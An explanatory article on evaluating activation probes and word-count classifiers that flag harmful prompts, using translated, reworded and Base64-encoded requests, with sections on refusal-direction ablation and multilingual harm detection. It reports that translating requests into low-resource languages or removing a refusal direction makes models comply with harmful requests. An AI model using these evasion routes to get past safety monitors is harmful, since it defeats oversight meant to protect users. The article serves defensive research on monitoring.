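# Testing activation probes against word-based classifiers with translated, reworded and encoded requests

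## What a probe and a word-based classifier each read

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers build probes to flag requests for help with something harmful, such as a weapon or a fraud, before the model answers. Probes add little computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. An older method, the word-based classifier, needs no language model. It counts the words in a prompt and learns from labelled examples which words appear more often in harmful prompts.

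Both methods can do very well on a standard test, so the probe's success is hard to interpret. The probe may have learned to recognize what a request asks for or, equally, the vocabulary that the harmful requests in its training data happened to share. One way to tell is to change a request's wording, language or spelling while keeping its meaning, and see which classifier still works.

### From a prompt to a vector

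Current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of *tokens*, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed list. Common English words usually get one token each, but rare words and words from languages that were scarce in the tokenizer's training data tend to break into several.

The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table, and a series of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention step lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but after a few layers it differs depending on whether "river" or "loan" came before it. The vectors after a given layer are the model's *activations* at that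 layer.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token in each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces about 2.6 million numbers. A probe normally uses a small fraction of them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, used one vector per prompt, taken from the last layer at the marker that closes the user's turn. A late position makes sense because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so only the last positions can hold information about the whole message. The exact position still matters a good deal. Moving four tokens further on, to the end of the formatted prompt, raised the share the probe caught from 43% to 65% in one collection of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71% to 29% in a collection of attacks hidden in emails.

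A linear probe turns the chosen vector into one number:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a constant. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, adjusts w and b on labelled prompts until harmful ones tend to score above zero and harmless ones below. The language model does not change. The weights w define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far along it a prompt's activation vector lies. A cruder way to get w, without fitting, is to subtract the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. Researchers call the result a harmfulness direction.

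### The same formula with word counts

A word-based classifier can keep this formula and change only x. Each entry of x now belongs to one word, word pair or short character sequence from the training prompts. The usual weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its simplest form is

entry = (times the term occurs in this prompt) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of training prompts and n the number that contain the term. With 1,000 training prompts, a word that occurs in all of them gets log(1) = 0 and drops out. A word that occurs in ten of them gets log(100), about 4.6, each time it appears. Fitting then gives "ransomware" a large positive weight and "recipe", probably, a negative one, and anyone can read those weights off the finished classifier.

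The entries of an activation vector aren't labeled with words as TF-IDF features are, but they carry context, which word counts discard. A TF-IDF classifier treats "car" and "automobile" as no more related than "car" and "soup". A prompt that shares no terms with the training data becomes a row of zeros, so its score is the bias b regardless of what it asks for.

A probe can still behave like a word counter. The model computes its activations from the same words that a word-based classifier reads, and the activations retain much of the information about which words occurred. The fitting procedure rewards any direction that separates the two training sets, so it doesn't favour meaning over vocabulary if both separate them equally well. On English data, classifiers based on word counts have sometimes matched probes.

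### Cut-offs, error rates and AUROC

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every prompt that scores above it. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful prompts flagged, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts flagged. Both rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC (AUC in some papers) does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

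Take four harmful and four harmless prompts, with invented scores and a cut-off of 0:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3.0, 2.2, 1.1, −0.4 | 0.5, −1.0, −1.8, −2.6 | 75% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Every score 2.5 lower | 0.5, −0.3, −1.4, −2.9 | −2.0, −3.5, −4.3, −5.1 | 25% | 0% | 0.94 |

The four harmful and four harmless prompts form sixteen harmful–harmless pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. In the lower row, every score has dropped by the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old cut-off now misses three of the four harmful prompts. This is a *threshold shift*, and moving the cut-off to −2.5 fixes it completely. Moving the cut-off can't fix a probe whose AUROC has fallen to 0.5, so a lower detection rate on altered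 prompts means little unless the AUROC is reported with it.

### Why a score near 1.0 settles little

Harmful and harmless prompts rarely come from the same source. A researcher might take the harmful ones from a collection written to test safety training and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions or an archive of office email. The two sets differ in topic, length, tone and punctuation as well as in harm, and either a probe or a word-based classifier can use any of these differences to separate them.

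Fomin measured how much such cues can inflate a result, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered direct harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. In ordinary cross-validation, which trains on part of the pooled data and tests on the rest, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When he left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

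Part of the explanation is that six of the benchmark's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A separate classifier on the same activations named the right dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Single-label datasets don't explain everything, though, because a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained on five datasets that mixed both labels. When Fomin removed the sixteen directions that best identified the source dataset, the probe did slightly worse on unseen datasets, which suggests that those directions also carry some of the signal about harm.

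Some of the drop may come from threshold shift between datasets, because the 0.912 pools scores from separately trained probes, and Fomin reports that the best cut-off varied widely from one held-out dataset to the next. More importantly, the prompts in a left-out dataset differ from the training prompts in wording and format, but often in the kind of attack too, so a probe could fail on them because it never saw that kind of attack in training. The study is good evidence that near-perfect scores overstate what a probe has learned, but it cannot show whether the unreliable cue was vocabulary.

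### What models share across languages

A probe may recognize translated requests better than a word-based classifier does. Inside a multilingual model, a sentence and its translation seem to have partly similar activations, even if they share no words.

In an early example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) studied activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of up to 34 million. A feature's strength is calculated with the probe formula, w·x + b, and negative values are set to zero. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in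 each of six languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The researchers presented this as only a quick check on one hand-picked feature.

Later studies examined how general the pattern is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in different languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) measured agreement between languages without using features. It compared a sentence's nearest neighbours among other English sentences with its translation's nearest neighbours among the other translations. In LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B, agreement between English and other languages peaked in the middle layers. *When Meanings Meet* (2026)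 summarises the account that several groups now favour, in which a model maps its input language into a shared concept space, processes it there, and maps the result to the output language.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether English has to dominate the training data for models to share features across languages. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up from 90% to 20% of the text, and scored each feature by how evenly it fired across the five languages. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained without English showed the same pattern. Four-layer models did not, so depth seems to matter. The models also had trouble with Arabic before shared features could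 help, because the tokenizer split Arabic words into fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble.

How much a model shares concepts across languages depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no sharing beyond chance between English and Mandarin in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, and more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), representations of different languages are also more similar when the languages are closer, the model is better and it was trained on more data. Sharing is therefore probably weakest for low-resource languages, those with little text in the training data, such as Amharic or Yoruba.

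The middle layers also carry information about which language the input is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to identify a sentence's language from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Across about 200 languages, its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.0) stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. Activations for Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences also clustered by language throughout the model. Martins and Dunn tested one small model, and they say their results do not rule out shared concepts in the same layers.

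The two findings are compatible if language and meaning occupy different directions in the same vector. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) offers some evidence for this from NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study took 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and treated each activation as the sum of an overall mean m, a shift ℓ for the language and a component c for the concept. In one condition, with bare words as input, different concepts were only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. Subtracting the language shift raised the ratio to 2.46.

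Put that sum into the probe formula and the score becomes

w·(m + ℓ + c) + b = w·c + w·ℓ + (w·m + b)

The term w·ℓ is the same for every prompt in a given language. If activations followed this pattern exactly, translating all the prompts would shift every score by the same amount, as in the lower row of the table, and the ranking would not change. The sum is at best an approximation, because real prompts are longer and messier than single words and a translation model differs from a chat model. But it explains how a probe could keep its AUROC in a new language and still miss most harmful requests at its old cut-off.

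These studies dealt with bridges, opposites, basic vocabulary and ordinary sentences, so they don't show whether a model also places *harmful* requests from different languages on the same side of a probe's boundary. Testing that requires a more controlled change than swapping one dataset for another. A *meaning-preserving surface change* alters the words, language, script or encoding of a request but not what it asks for. Examples include translation, paraphrase, euphemism and simple encodings. The probe and the word-based classifier are both trained on plain English, then score the altered prompts without retraining, which is called *transfer*. If the word-based classifier does no better than chance while the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, the probe must have been using more than English vocabulary.

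## How the test is built, and what a failing word-based classifier proves

Researchers start with English prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. They fit the probe and the word-based classifier on some of the prompts, then apply a surface change, T, to the rest, so that each prompt x becomes T(x). T might translate the prompt into Swahili or encode it in Base64, which turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers then score the altered prompts with both classifiers, without refitting either, and compute an AUROC for each.

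A harmful–harmless pair with tied scores counts as half a win, a common convention that Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, also follows. Ties hardly ever occur with a probe, but they matter a great deal for a word-based classifier. The simplest summary of the test is the difference between the two results:

gap(T) = AUROC of the probe on T(x) − AUROC of the word-based classifier on T(x)

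In an invented example, translating the requests from plain English lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.90 and the word-based classifier's from 0.97 to 0.52. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.38, even though the probe gets worse. A report of the gap should therefore also give both AUROCs and the probe's drop, which is 0.09 here.

### What has to stay fixed

Testing a probe "without refitting" means keeping its layer, token position, scaling constants and cut-off fixed as well as its weights, because tuning any of these on altered prompts would leak information about those prompts into the probe. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested transfer from English to nine languages. They fitted a logistic regression at every layer using only English activations and kept the layer with the best cross-validated English AUROC. Aziz, Hanif and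 Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, instead pooled activations from ten well-resourced languages and applied the resulting harmfulness direction to prompts in 23 languages, so their direction may already exclude some features specific to English.

Researchers have to apply the same change to the harmless prompts too. If they translated only the harmful ones, any classifier that could tell Swahili from English would get a perfect score.

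A request and its altered version should also fall on the same side of the split between training and test prompts. Balani and Panda instead trained on all 450 English prompts and then scored translations of those same prompts. Each activation vector had at least 3,584 numbers, so a probe can fit the individual prompts. A translation whose activations resemble the original's could then get the right score even if the probe had learned nothing general. The word-based classifier can't benefit in this way because the translation shares no terms with the original. The overlap could inflate the gap between the probe and the classifier, especially in languages that the model handles much like English.

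Success under one transformation also doesn't guarantee success under another. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guard models, which screen the instructions that AI agents receive. Under typos and several kinds of English rewording, no general-purpose guard's rate of changed verdicts was more than 1.4 percentage points above its control rate. Translation had a larger effect on every guard that was affected at all. Different transformations can also share a flaw. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that three of its four transformations, including the paraphrase, passed through the same Chinese machine-translation system, which explains part of the agreement between them.

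### Why the word-based classifier falls to chance

An example word-based classifier has b = −0.2 and three nonzero weights: +2.0 for "steal", −1.5 for "wash" and +0.1 for "car". It uses plain counts instead of TF-IDF to keep the arithmetic short.

| Prompt | Words with a weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How can I steal a car? | steal, car | 2.0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.9 |
| How can I wash a car? | wash, car | −1.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −1.6 |
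| Ninawezaje kuiba gari? (the first prompt in Swahili) | none | −0.2 |
| Ninawezaje kuosha gari? (the second prompt in Swahili) | none | −0.2 |

The harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one in English, but the two tie in Swahili. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless Swahili prompts, all 10,000 pairs would tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC would be 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. At a cut-off of zero this classifier lets every Swahili prompt through, but if b were +0.2 it would flag every one. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also ignores words that were absent from the training texts, as its guide to *feature extraction* explains.

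This result is predictable without running the experiment. The same kind of classifier, if its job were to spot roses, would also fall to 0.5 on Swahili questions about gardening. The drop confirms that T removed the vocabulary, which is worth checking, but it is a fact about the classifier's word list. When the word-based classifier scores exactly 0.5, the gap is the probe's AUROC minus 0.5, so it adds no information beyond the AUROC.

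Translation rarely removes all overlap with the original wording. Names such as "Windows" or "Telegram" pass through unchanged, and "virus" is the same word in English, Spanish and German. A classifier that counts character sequences also picks up smaller overlaps, such as the "bom" in "bomu", the Swahili for bomb. Some overlaps are coincidental, such as the German "die", which means "the". An English classifier that had learned a large positive weight for "die" would raise the scores of many German prompts, harmful and harmless alike. A frozen word-based classifier can therefore score somewhat above or below 0.5, and well above it between closely related languages.

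Almost any translation preserves length and punctuation. Balani and Panda ranked harmful instructions from AdvBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca by token count alone, and reached an AUROC of 0.688. On XSTest, where the two classes resemble each other by design, the same method reached only 0.534. The frozen word-based classifier in the toy example cannot use length, because unknown words add nothing to its score. A probe might, since activations can carry information about how long a text is. A probe that scored 0.69 on translated AdvBench and Alpaca prompts would have a gap of 0.19 but might only be measuring length.

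The remedy is to subtract the strongest text baseline instead of the weakest:

strict gap(T) = AUROC of the probe on T(x) − highest AUROC of any text baseline on T(x)

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule with accuracy instead of AUROC. Each baseline either always guesses the more common class or is a classifier fitted to the text. The paper counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats every baseline.

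### What the collapse leaves open about the probe

Research on natural language inference had already examined this question. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers check such datasets by training a model on the hypothesis alone. If that model does well, the hypotheses contain clues to the answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) examines what follows when the restricted model does badly. The researchers copied each example three times, once per answer, and replaced the premise with the answer itself, such as the word "Entailment". A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, because it receives the same sentence with three different labels. A model that also receives the premise can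 score 100% without understanding the text.

Milder versions of the problem appear in real data. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, a hypothesis-only model reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. The failure of a restricted baseline rules out only the shortcut it was built to use, and nobody can list all the others.

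If a word-based classifier fails on Swahili prompts, English vocabulary can't separate the classes in those prompts. Length, topic, or the difference between a command and a question might still separate them. The evidence about the probe is its own AUROC on the Swahili prompts, and only a test that removes a particular cue can show whether the probe was relying on it.

If a word-based classifier matches a probe at 0.97 on English prompts, the probe could be counting words, but the match doesn't prove that it is. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes a similar point about natural language inference models. It edited the context of examples so that models given only part of the input would fail. Models given the full input largely succeeded on these examples, even though the datasets contained shortcuts.

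### Three text baselines

The frozen English classifier is only the weakest text baseline. A second is trained on labelled prompts in the altered form. A third converts the altered prompt back into English and then applies the frozen English classifier.

The retrained baseline behaves in a way that is easy to misread. Suppose T replaces each English word with its own invented word: "steal" becomes "blick" everywhere, "wash" becomes "dorp", and so on through the vocabulary. The training data for a word-based classifier is a table with one row per prompt and one column per word. After the substitution, the column that was headed "steal" is headed "blick" and holds the same counts. The number of prompts containing the word, n, hasn't changed either, so the TF-IDF factor log(N / n) is the same. Logistic regression picks the weights that minimise

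(prediction errors on the training prompts) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

and neither part depends on the column headings. The fitted weight for "blick" equals the old weight for "steal", and every prompt gets the score it had in English. Accuracy and AUROC are identical, and the argument holds for word pairs too. It fails only if some step works on spelling, such as a list of common English words to discard.

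A retrained word-count classifier can score 0.97 on text that no reader could understand, because its score measures how consistently words go with labels in the altered collection. A probe retrained on the altered prompts, called the own-language probe, may have the same problem. If the activations differ for "blick" and "dorp", it can learn which word goes with harm even when the model doesn't represent what either word means. A frozen probe can't do this, because its weights were fixed before it was run on the altered text.

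A word-based classifier retrained on Swahili translations will score somewhat differently from the English one, because translation changes the word counts. For example, the single word "ninawezaje" means "how can I". Even so, the choice between a frozen and a retrained baseline can matter more than anything else in the comparison. Schwarz trained word and character classifiers on a broad English collection, where they reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. On pairs of harmful and harmless English prompts about the same topic, the frozen classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567. Retraining on pairs from the new collection raised both to about 0.95.

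A retrained baseline also improves with more labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text reached 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A transferred probe reached 0.952 without any labelled examples from that dataset. Anyone who reports a retrained baseline should therefore say how many labels it was trained on.

Decoding the requests before classifying them gives the most demanding comparison. Base64 is exactly reversible, so decoding returns the original prompts, and the frozen English classifier has the same AUROC as on plain English. If that was 0.99, no probe can beat it by more than 0.01. Translating back to English recovers the original less completely, because the machine translator may choose "rob" where the original had "steal". Unlike the probe, this baseline requires someone to know which change was applied. With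 a translator, it also no longer works from word counts alone, because the translator is itself a large model trained to preserve meaning.

Beating each baseline supports a different claim:

- A probe that beats the **frozen English** classifier by a clear margin uses something other than English vocabulary, though possibly only length or topic.
- A frozen probe that beats the **retrained** classifier carries information about the labels that word counts in the altered text didn't supply, even with examples to learn from. Losing proves much less, because the baseline had labels from the test collection and could learn quirks of how its prompts were gathered. The fair opponent for it is an own-language probe trained on the same labels.
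- A probe that beats **decode-then-classify** is useful as a detector, because a cheap clean-up of the input would not have done the job. Losing to it says nothing about whether the probe follows meaning.

### Keeping the words and changing the request

Testing with translated requests can't distinguish a probe that detects harmful requests from one that detects dangerous subjects. A probe that responds to the idea of a bomb in any language would flag both a Swahili request for help building one and a Swahili question about how bomb disposal teams work.

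The converse test keeps the wording as close as possible and changes what the prompt asks for. XSTest, which Balani and Panda also used, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts to them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the example pair "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" A probe that responds only to "kill" gives both a high score.

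In the cleanest case, the two prompts contain exactly the same words, as in "How can I help the police avoid a trap set by smugglers?" and "How can I help smugglers avoid a trap set by the police?" A classifier that counts single words must give them equal scores, so here too it fails by construction. Published test sets match their prompts less closely. Tsatsos tested four text-only baselines: single words, words plus word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. Those that needed fitting used the same kind of logistic regression as his probes. The character sequences did best on XSTest, at 0.728, so a classifier can still learn something from that test set's wording alone.

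The converse test shows different things depending on the probe's training data. Tsatsos trained on XSTest itself, holding out one type of safe prompt at a time together with its unsafe contrast, which tests whether the activations contain the distinction. Schwarz trained on a broad collection and applied the probe unchanged to his matched pairs, which tests whether that probe had learned the distinction. Researchers have to run both tests on the same frozen probe to interpret the results together.

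| What the probe responds to | New words, same request (for example, translation) | Similar words, different request |
|---|---|---|
| English words common in harmful prompts | Fails | Fails |
| Dangerous topics or alarming content, in any language | Passes | Fails |
| Whether the request asks for harm, in any language | Passes | Passes |
| Whether the request asks for harm, in English only | Fails | Passes |

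*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a similar two-sided design to test language models that grade responses against a written policy. Rewording the policy without changing its content should not change a judge's verdicts, while changing one element of the policy should shift them in a predictable direction.

The second row of the table shows why good transfer under translation is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe that detects topic rather than harm passes the translation test whenever the harmless prompts are about recipes and email, and in some languages replacing those prompts with harder ones changes the result sharply. The result in the last row could mean that the probe depends on how English expresses harm, or that the model did not understand the altered text, so there was nothing for the probe to detect.

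"Passes" and "fails" simplify an AUROC that can fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0, so the cutoff between them needs to be set in advance. Schwarz specified his criteria before running the evaluation. Among other conditions, a probe's AUROC had to start at 0.95 or higher on the broad collection and drop by more than 0.10 on matched pairs, using the lower end of each confidence interval.

Even a probe that passes both tests can detect harm only from what is in the prompt. According to Schwarz, the correct label depends on the text, the person's intent and the context, including whether the person has authorization. A request to analyse malware can be legitimate from one person and not from another, and a probe on the prompt's activations can't distinguish the two cases if the prompt doesn't indicate which applies.

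### Conditions for a valid test

A failed transfer counts against the probe only if the transformation T kept the meaning of the request, the harmful or harmless label still fits, and the model could make sense of the altered text. All three conditions are easier to establish for an encoding than for a euphemism.

Base64 meets the first condition by definition, since decoding recovers the original exactly. Translation comes close. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a language model to audit translations of 296 harmful requests into lower-resource languages, and found that the harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of them, depending on the language. If 6.4% of the "harmful" prompts became harmless in translation, and an otherwise perfect detector scored them like any other harmless prompt, its AUROC would be 0.936 × 1 + 0.064 × 0.5,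 or about 0.97, so errors on that scale can't explain a fall to 0.6.

A euphemism is less explicit than the words it replaces, so it usually loses some of their meaning. "Take care of him" can mean nurse him or kill him. If 30% of the reworded prompts no longer asked for anything harmful, the same arithmetic would cap a perfect detector at 0.85, and no decoder can identify those prompts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* faced a related difficulty. Machine translation could produce its paraphrases and translations, but recasting requests as indirect or hypothetical questions required a language model, and the researchers then had to verify that the intent had survived.

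A request's label can become wrong even when its meaning is unchanged. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that which requests are worth refusing varies with culture, law and language. Encoding a request doesn't raise this problem, because the audience and the law stay the same. With a euphemism, the label depends on the reader. Some people would read "Where can I buy snow?" as a question about cocaine and others as an odd question about weather, so a collection could contain the identical sentence under both labels.

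Euphemisms are also hard to apply equally to harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers can translate or encode every prompt, but there is no euphemism for "How do I wash a car?" If they reword only the harmful prompts, a probe can score well by detecting vague phrasing instead of harm. If they also make the harmless prompts vague, the result depends on how well the wording they invent matches the vagueness of the harmful prompts.

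In practice, encodings cause the most trouble for the third condition. A small model may be unable to read Base64, and a tokenizer can make even ordinary text hard to read. Balani and Panda counted an average of 1.07 tokens per English word for Mandarin in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.19 for Telugu. Longer token sequences can also put part of a request beyond the tokens the probe reads. Schwarz's main probe used only the first 64 tokens of a prompt. When he inserted spaces and underscores into one set of prompts, every altered prompt ran past that limit, so he could not tell whether a changed score came from the new spelling or from the missing text.

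If a model can't read Base64, it will decode the text wrongly when asked, and comparing its output with the original exposes the error. A misread euphemism is harder to detect, because a model that takes "snow" literally still writes fluent, sensible text about snow. Asking the model what the sentence might mean doesn't show whether it understood the euphemism when the probe took its reading, because the question may lead it to an interpretation it hadn't formed when it first processed the prompt.

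## Whether probes trained on English work on translated requests

Researchers have tested translation more than any other surface change. A probe trained on English, or on several well-resourced languages, usually still ranks translated harmful requests above translated harmless ones, often with an AUROC above 0.85. But its scores tend to be lower in the new language, so a cut-off chosen for the training languages can miss many harmful requests. Most of the good results come from tests with easy negatives, which are harmless prompts from an unrelated source. The main studies also did not run a word-based classifier on the same translations.

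### Directions that control refusal

The earliest of this work, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examines whether refusal works the same way inside a model in every language. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples, and the models often answer the same requests in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset by translating English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the 572 harmful test prompts in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

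Wang and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in the same way as a harmfulness direction, except that they first discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. They did this at every layer, at the tokens that follow the request, and kept the direction whose removal reduced refusals most. Removing a direction r, scaled to length 1, from an activation x means computing

x′ = x − (r·x) r

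Since r·r = 1, the new activation has r·x′ = r·x − r·x = 0. The rest of the computation then runs on an activation with no component along r.

Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance approaching or passing 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction to the activations lowered compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

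Ivanova repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B with three less-resourced languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from 5% to 93%, whereas removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. Directions therefore transfer well from languages in which the model already refuses, but poorly from those in which it doesn't. This is encouraging for probes trained on English, but a probe frozen at a single layer could miss a signal that appears later in another language. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and Ivanova had extracted the English direction at layer 30.

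None of this shows that a direction can detect harm in translated text. The removal tests used only harmful prompts, so they can't produce a false-positive rate or an AUROC. They also intervened on the model, while a probe only reads from it. If refusals in all languages depend on one late step, removing that step will stop them all, even in a language where the model rarely separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues similarly describe their analysis as "downstream" of the model's recognition of harm.

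*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that a model's activations encode harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model refused at the last formatting token. Removing the formatting tokens lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. Steering the model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could produce refusals, but the two had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them.

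The reading position therefore affects what a probe detects. Balani and Panda say their probe targets harmfulness, but they read the last token after adding the chat format, which is where the 2025 paper found the refusal signal. This hardly matters in English, because models refuse most harmful requests and the labels for harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide. In Amharic, a model may refuse almost nothing, and a probe that reads the refusal decision could then do little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

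Wang and colleagues proposed instead that models give unsafe answers in other languages because they separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly than in English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the groups overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Weak separation can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with harmful requests over twenty times as often in Yoruba as in German, even though Yoruba was better separated.

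### Detecting harm in 23 languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, its activations may fail to distinguish that request from a harmless one, or they may distinguish it without leading to a refusal. The refusal rate is the same either way. Aziz and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with an extended version of PolyRefuse covering 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages:

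- **High-resource (above 1%):** English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.
- **Medium-resource (0.1% to 1%):** Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian.
- **Low-resource (below 0.1%):** Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

The test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal.

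Averaged over the models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma's rate fell least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they answered most requests of both kinds. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 92.5% of 600 responses. In most of the disagreements, the judge had wrongly called a response a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

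Aziz and colleagues used the harmfulness direction pooled over the ten high-resource languages as their detector. They scaled it to length 1 and applied it to each prompt's final token. For each model, they chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most, which was layer 15 for Qwen, 20 for Gemma and 10 for Llama.

The direction still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the other languages. AUROC stayed above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and even the weakest results for low-resource languages were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate, so the models' activations contained usable information about whether a request was harmful in many cases where the models answered it.

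### Lower scores and a new cut-off

In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower harmfulness scores on average than those in high-resource languages. A cut-off chosen on the high-resource prompts can therefore miss them. If only the harmful prompts' scores fall, they move closer to the harmless prompts' scores. This can lower the AUROC too, and a new cut-off then only partly fixes the problem.

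Aziz and colleagues kept the probe's direction fixed, chose a new cut-off from a few labelled prompts in the target language, and measured F1 on held-out prompts. The original cut-off often gave poor results, especially for Qwen and Llama. Resetting it with one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often improved them. Using the same examples to estimate a new direction usually did worse than resetting the cut-off, which makes sense because a new direction requires estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

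Adjusting a cut-off on target-language labels can make a useless score look good. The test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of

2 × 572 / (2 × 572 + 500) ≈ 0.70

As a control, the researchers replaced the learned direction with a random one and tuned its cut-off on the same examples. At every sample size of one or more examples per class, a classifier built from the learned directions beat the random one in all three models, with the widest margin in Gemma. Tuning the cut-off alone therefore does not explain the result.

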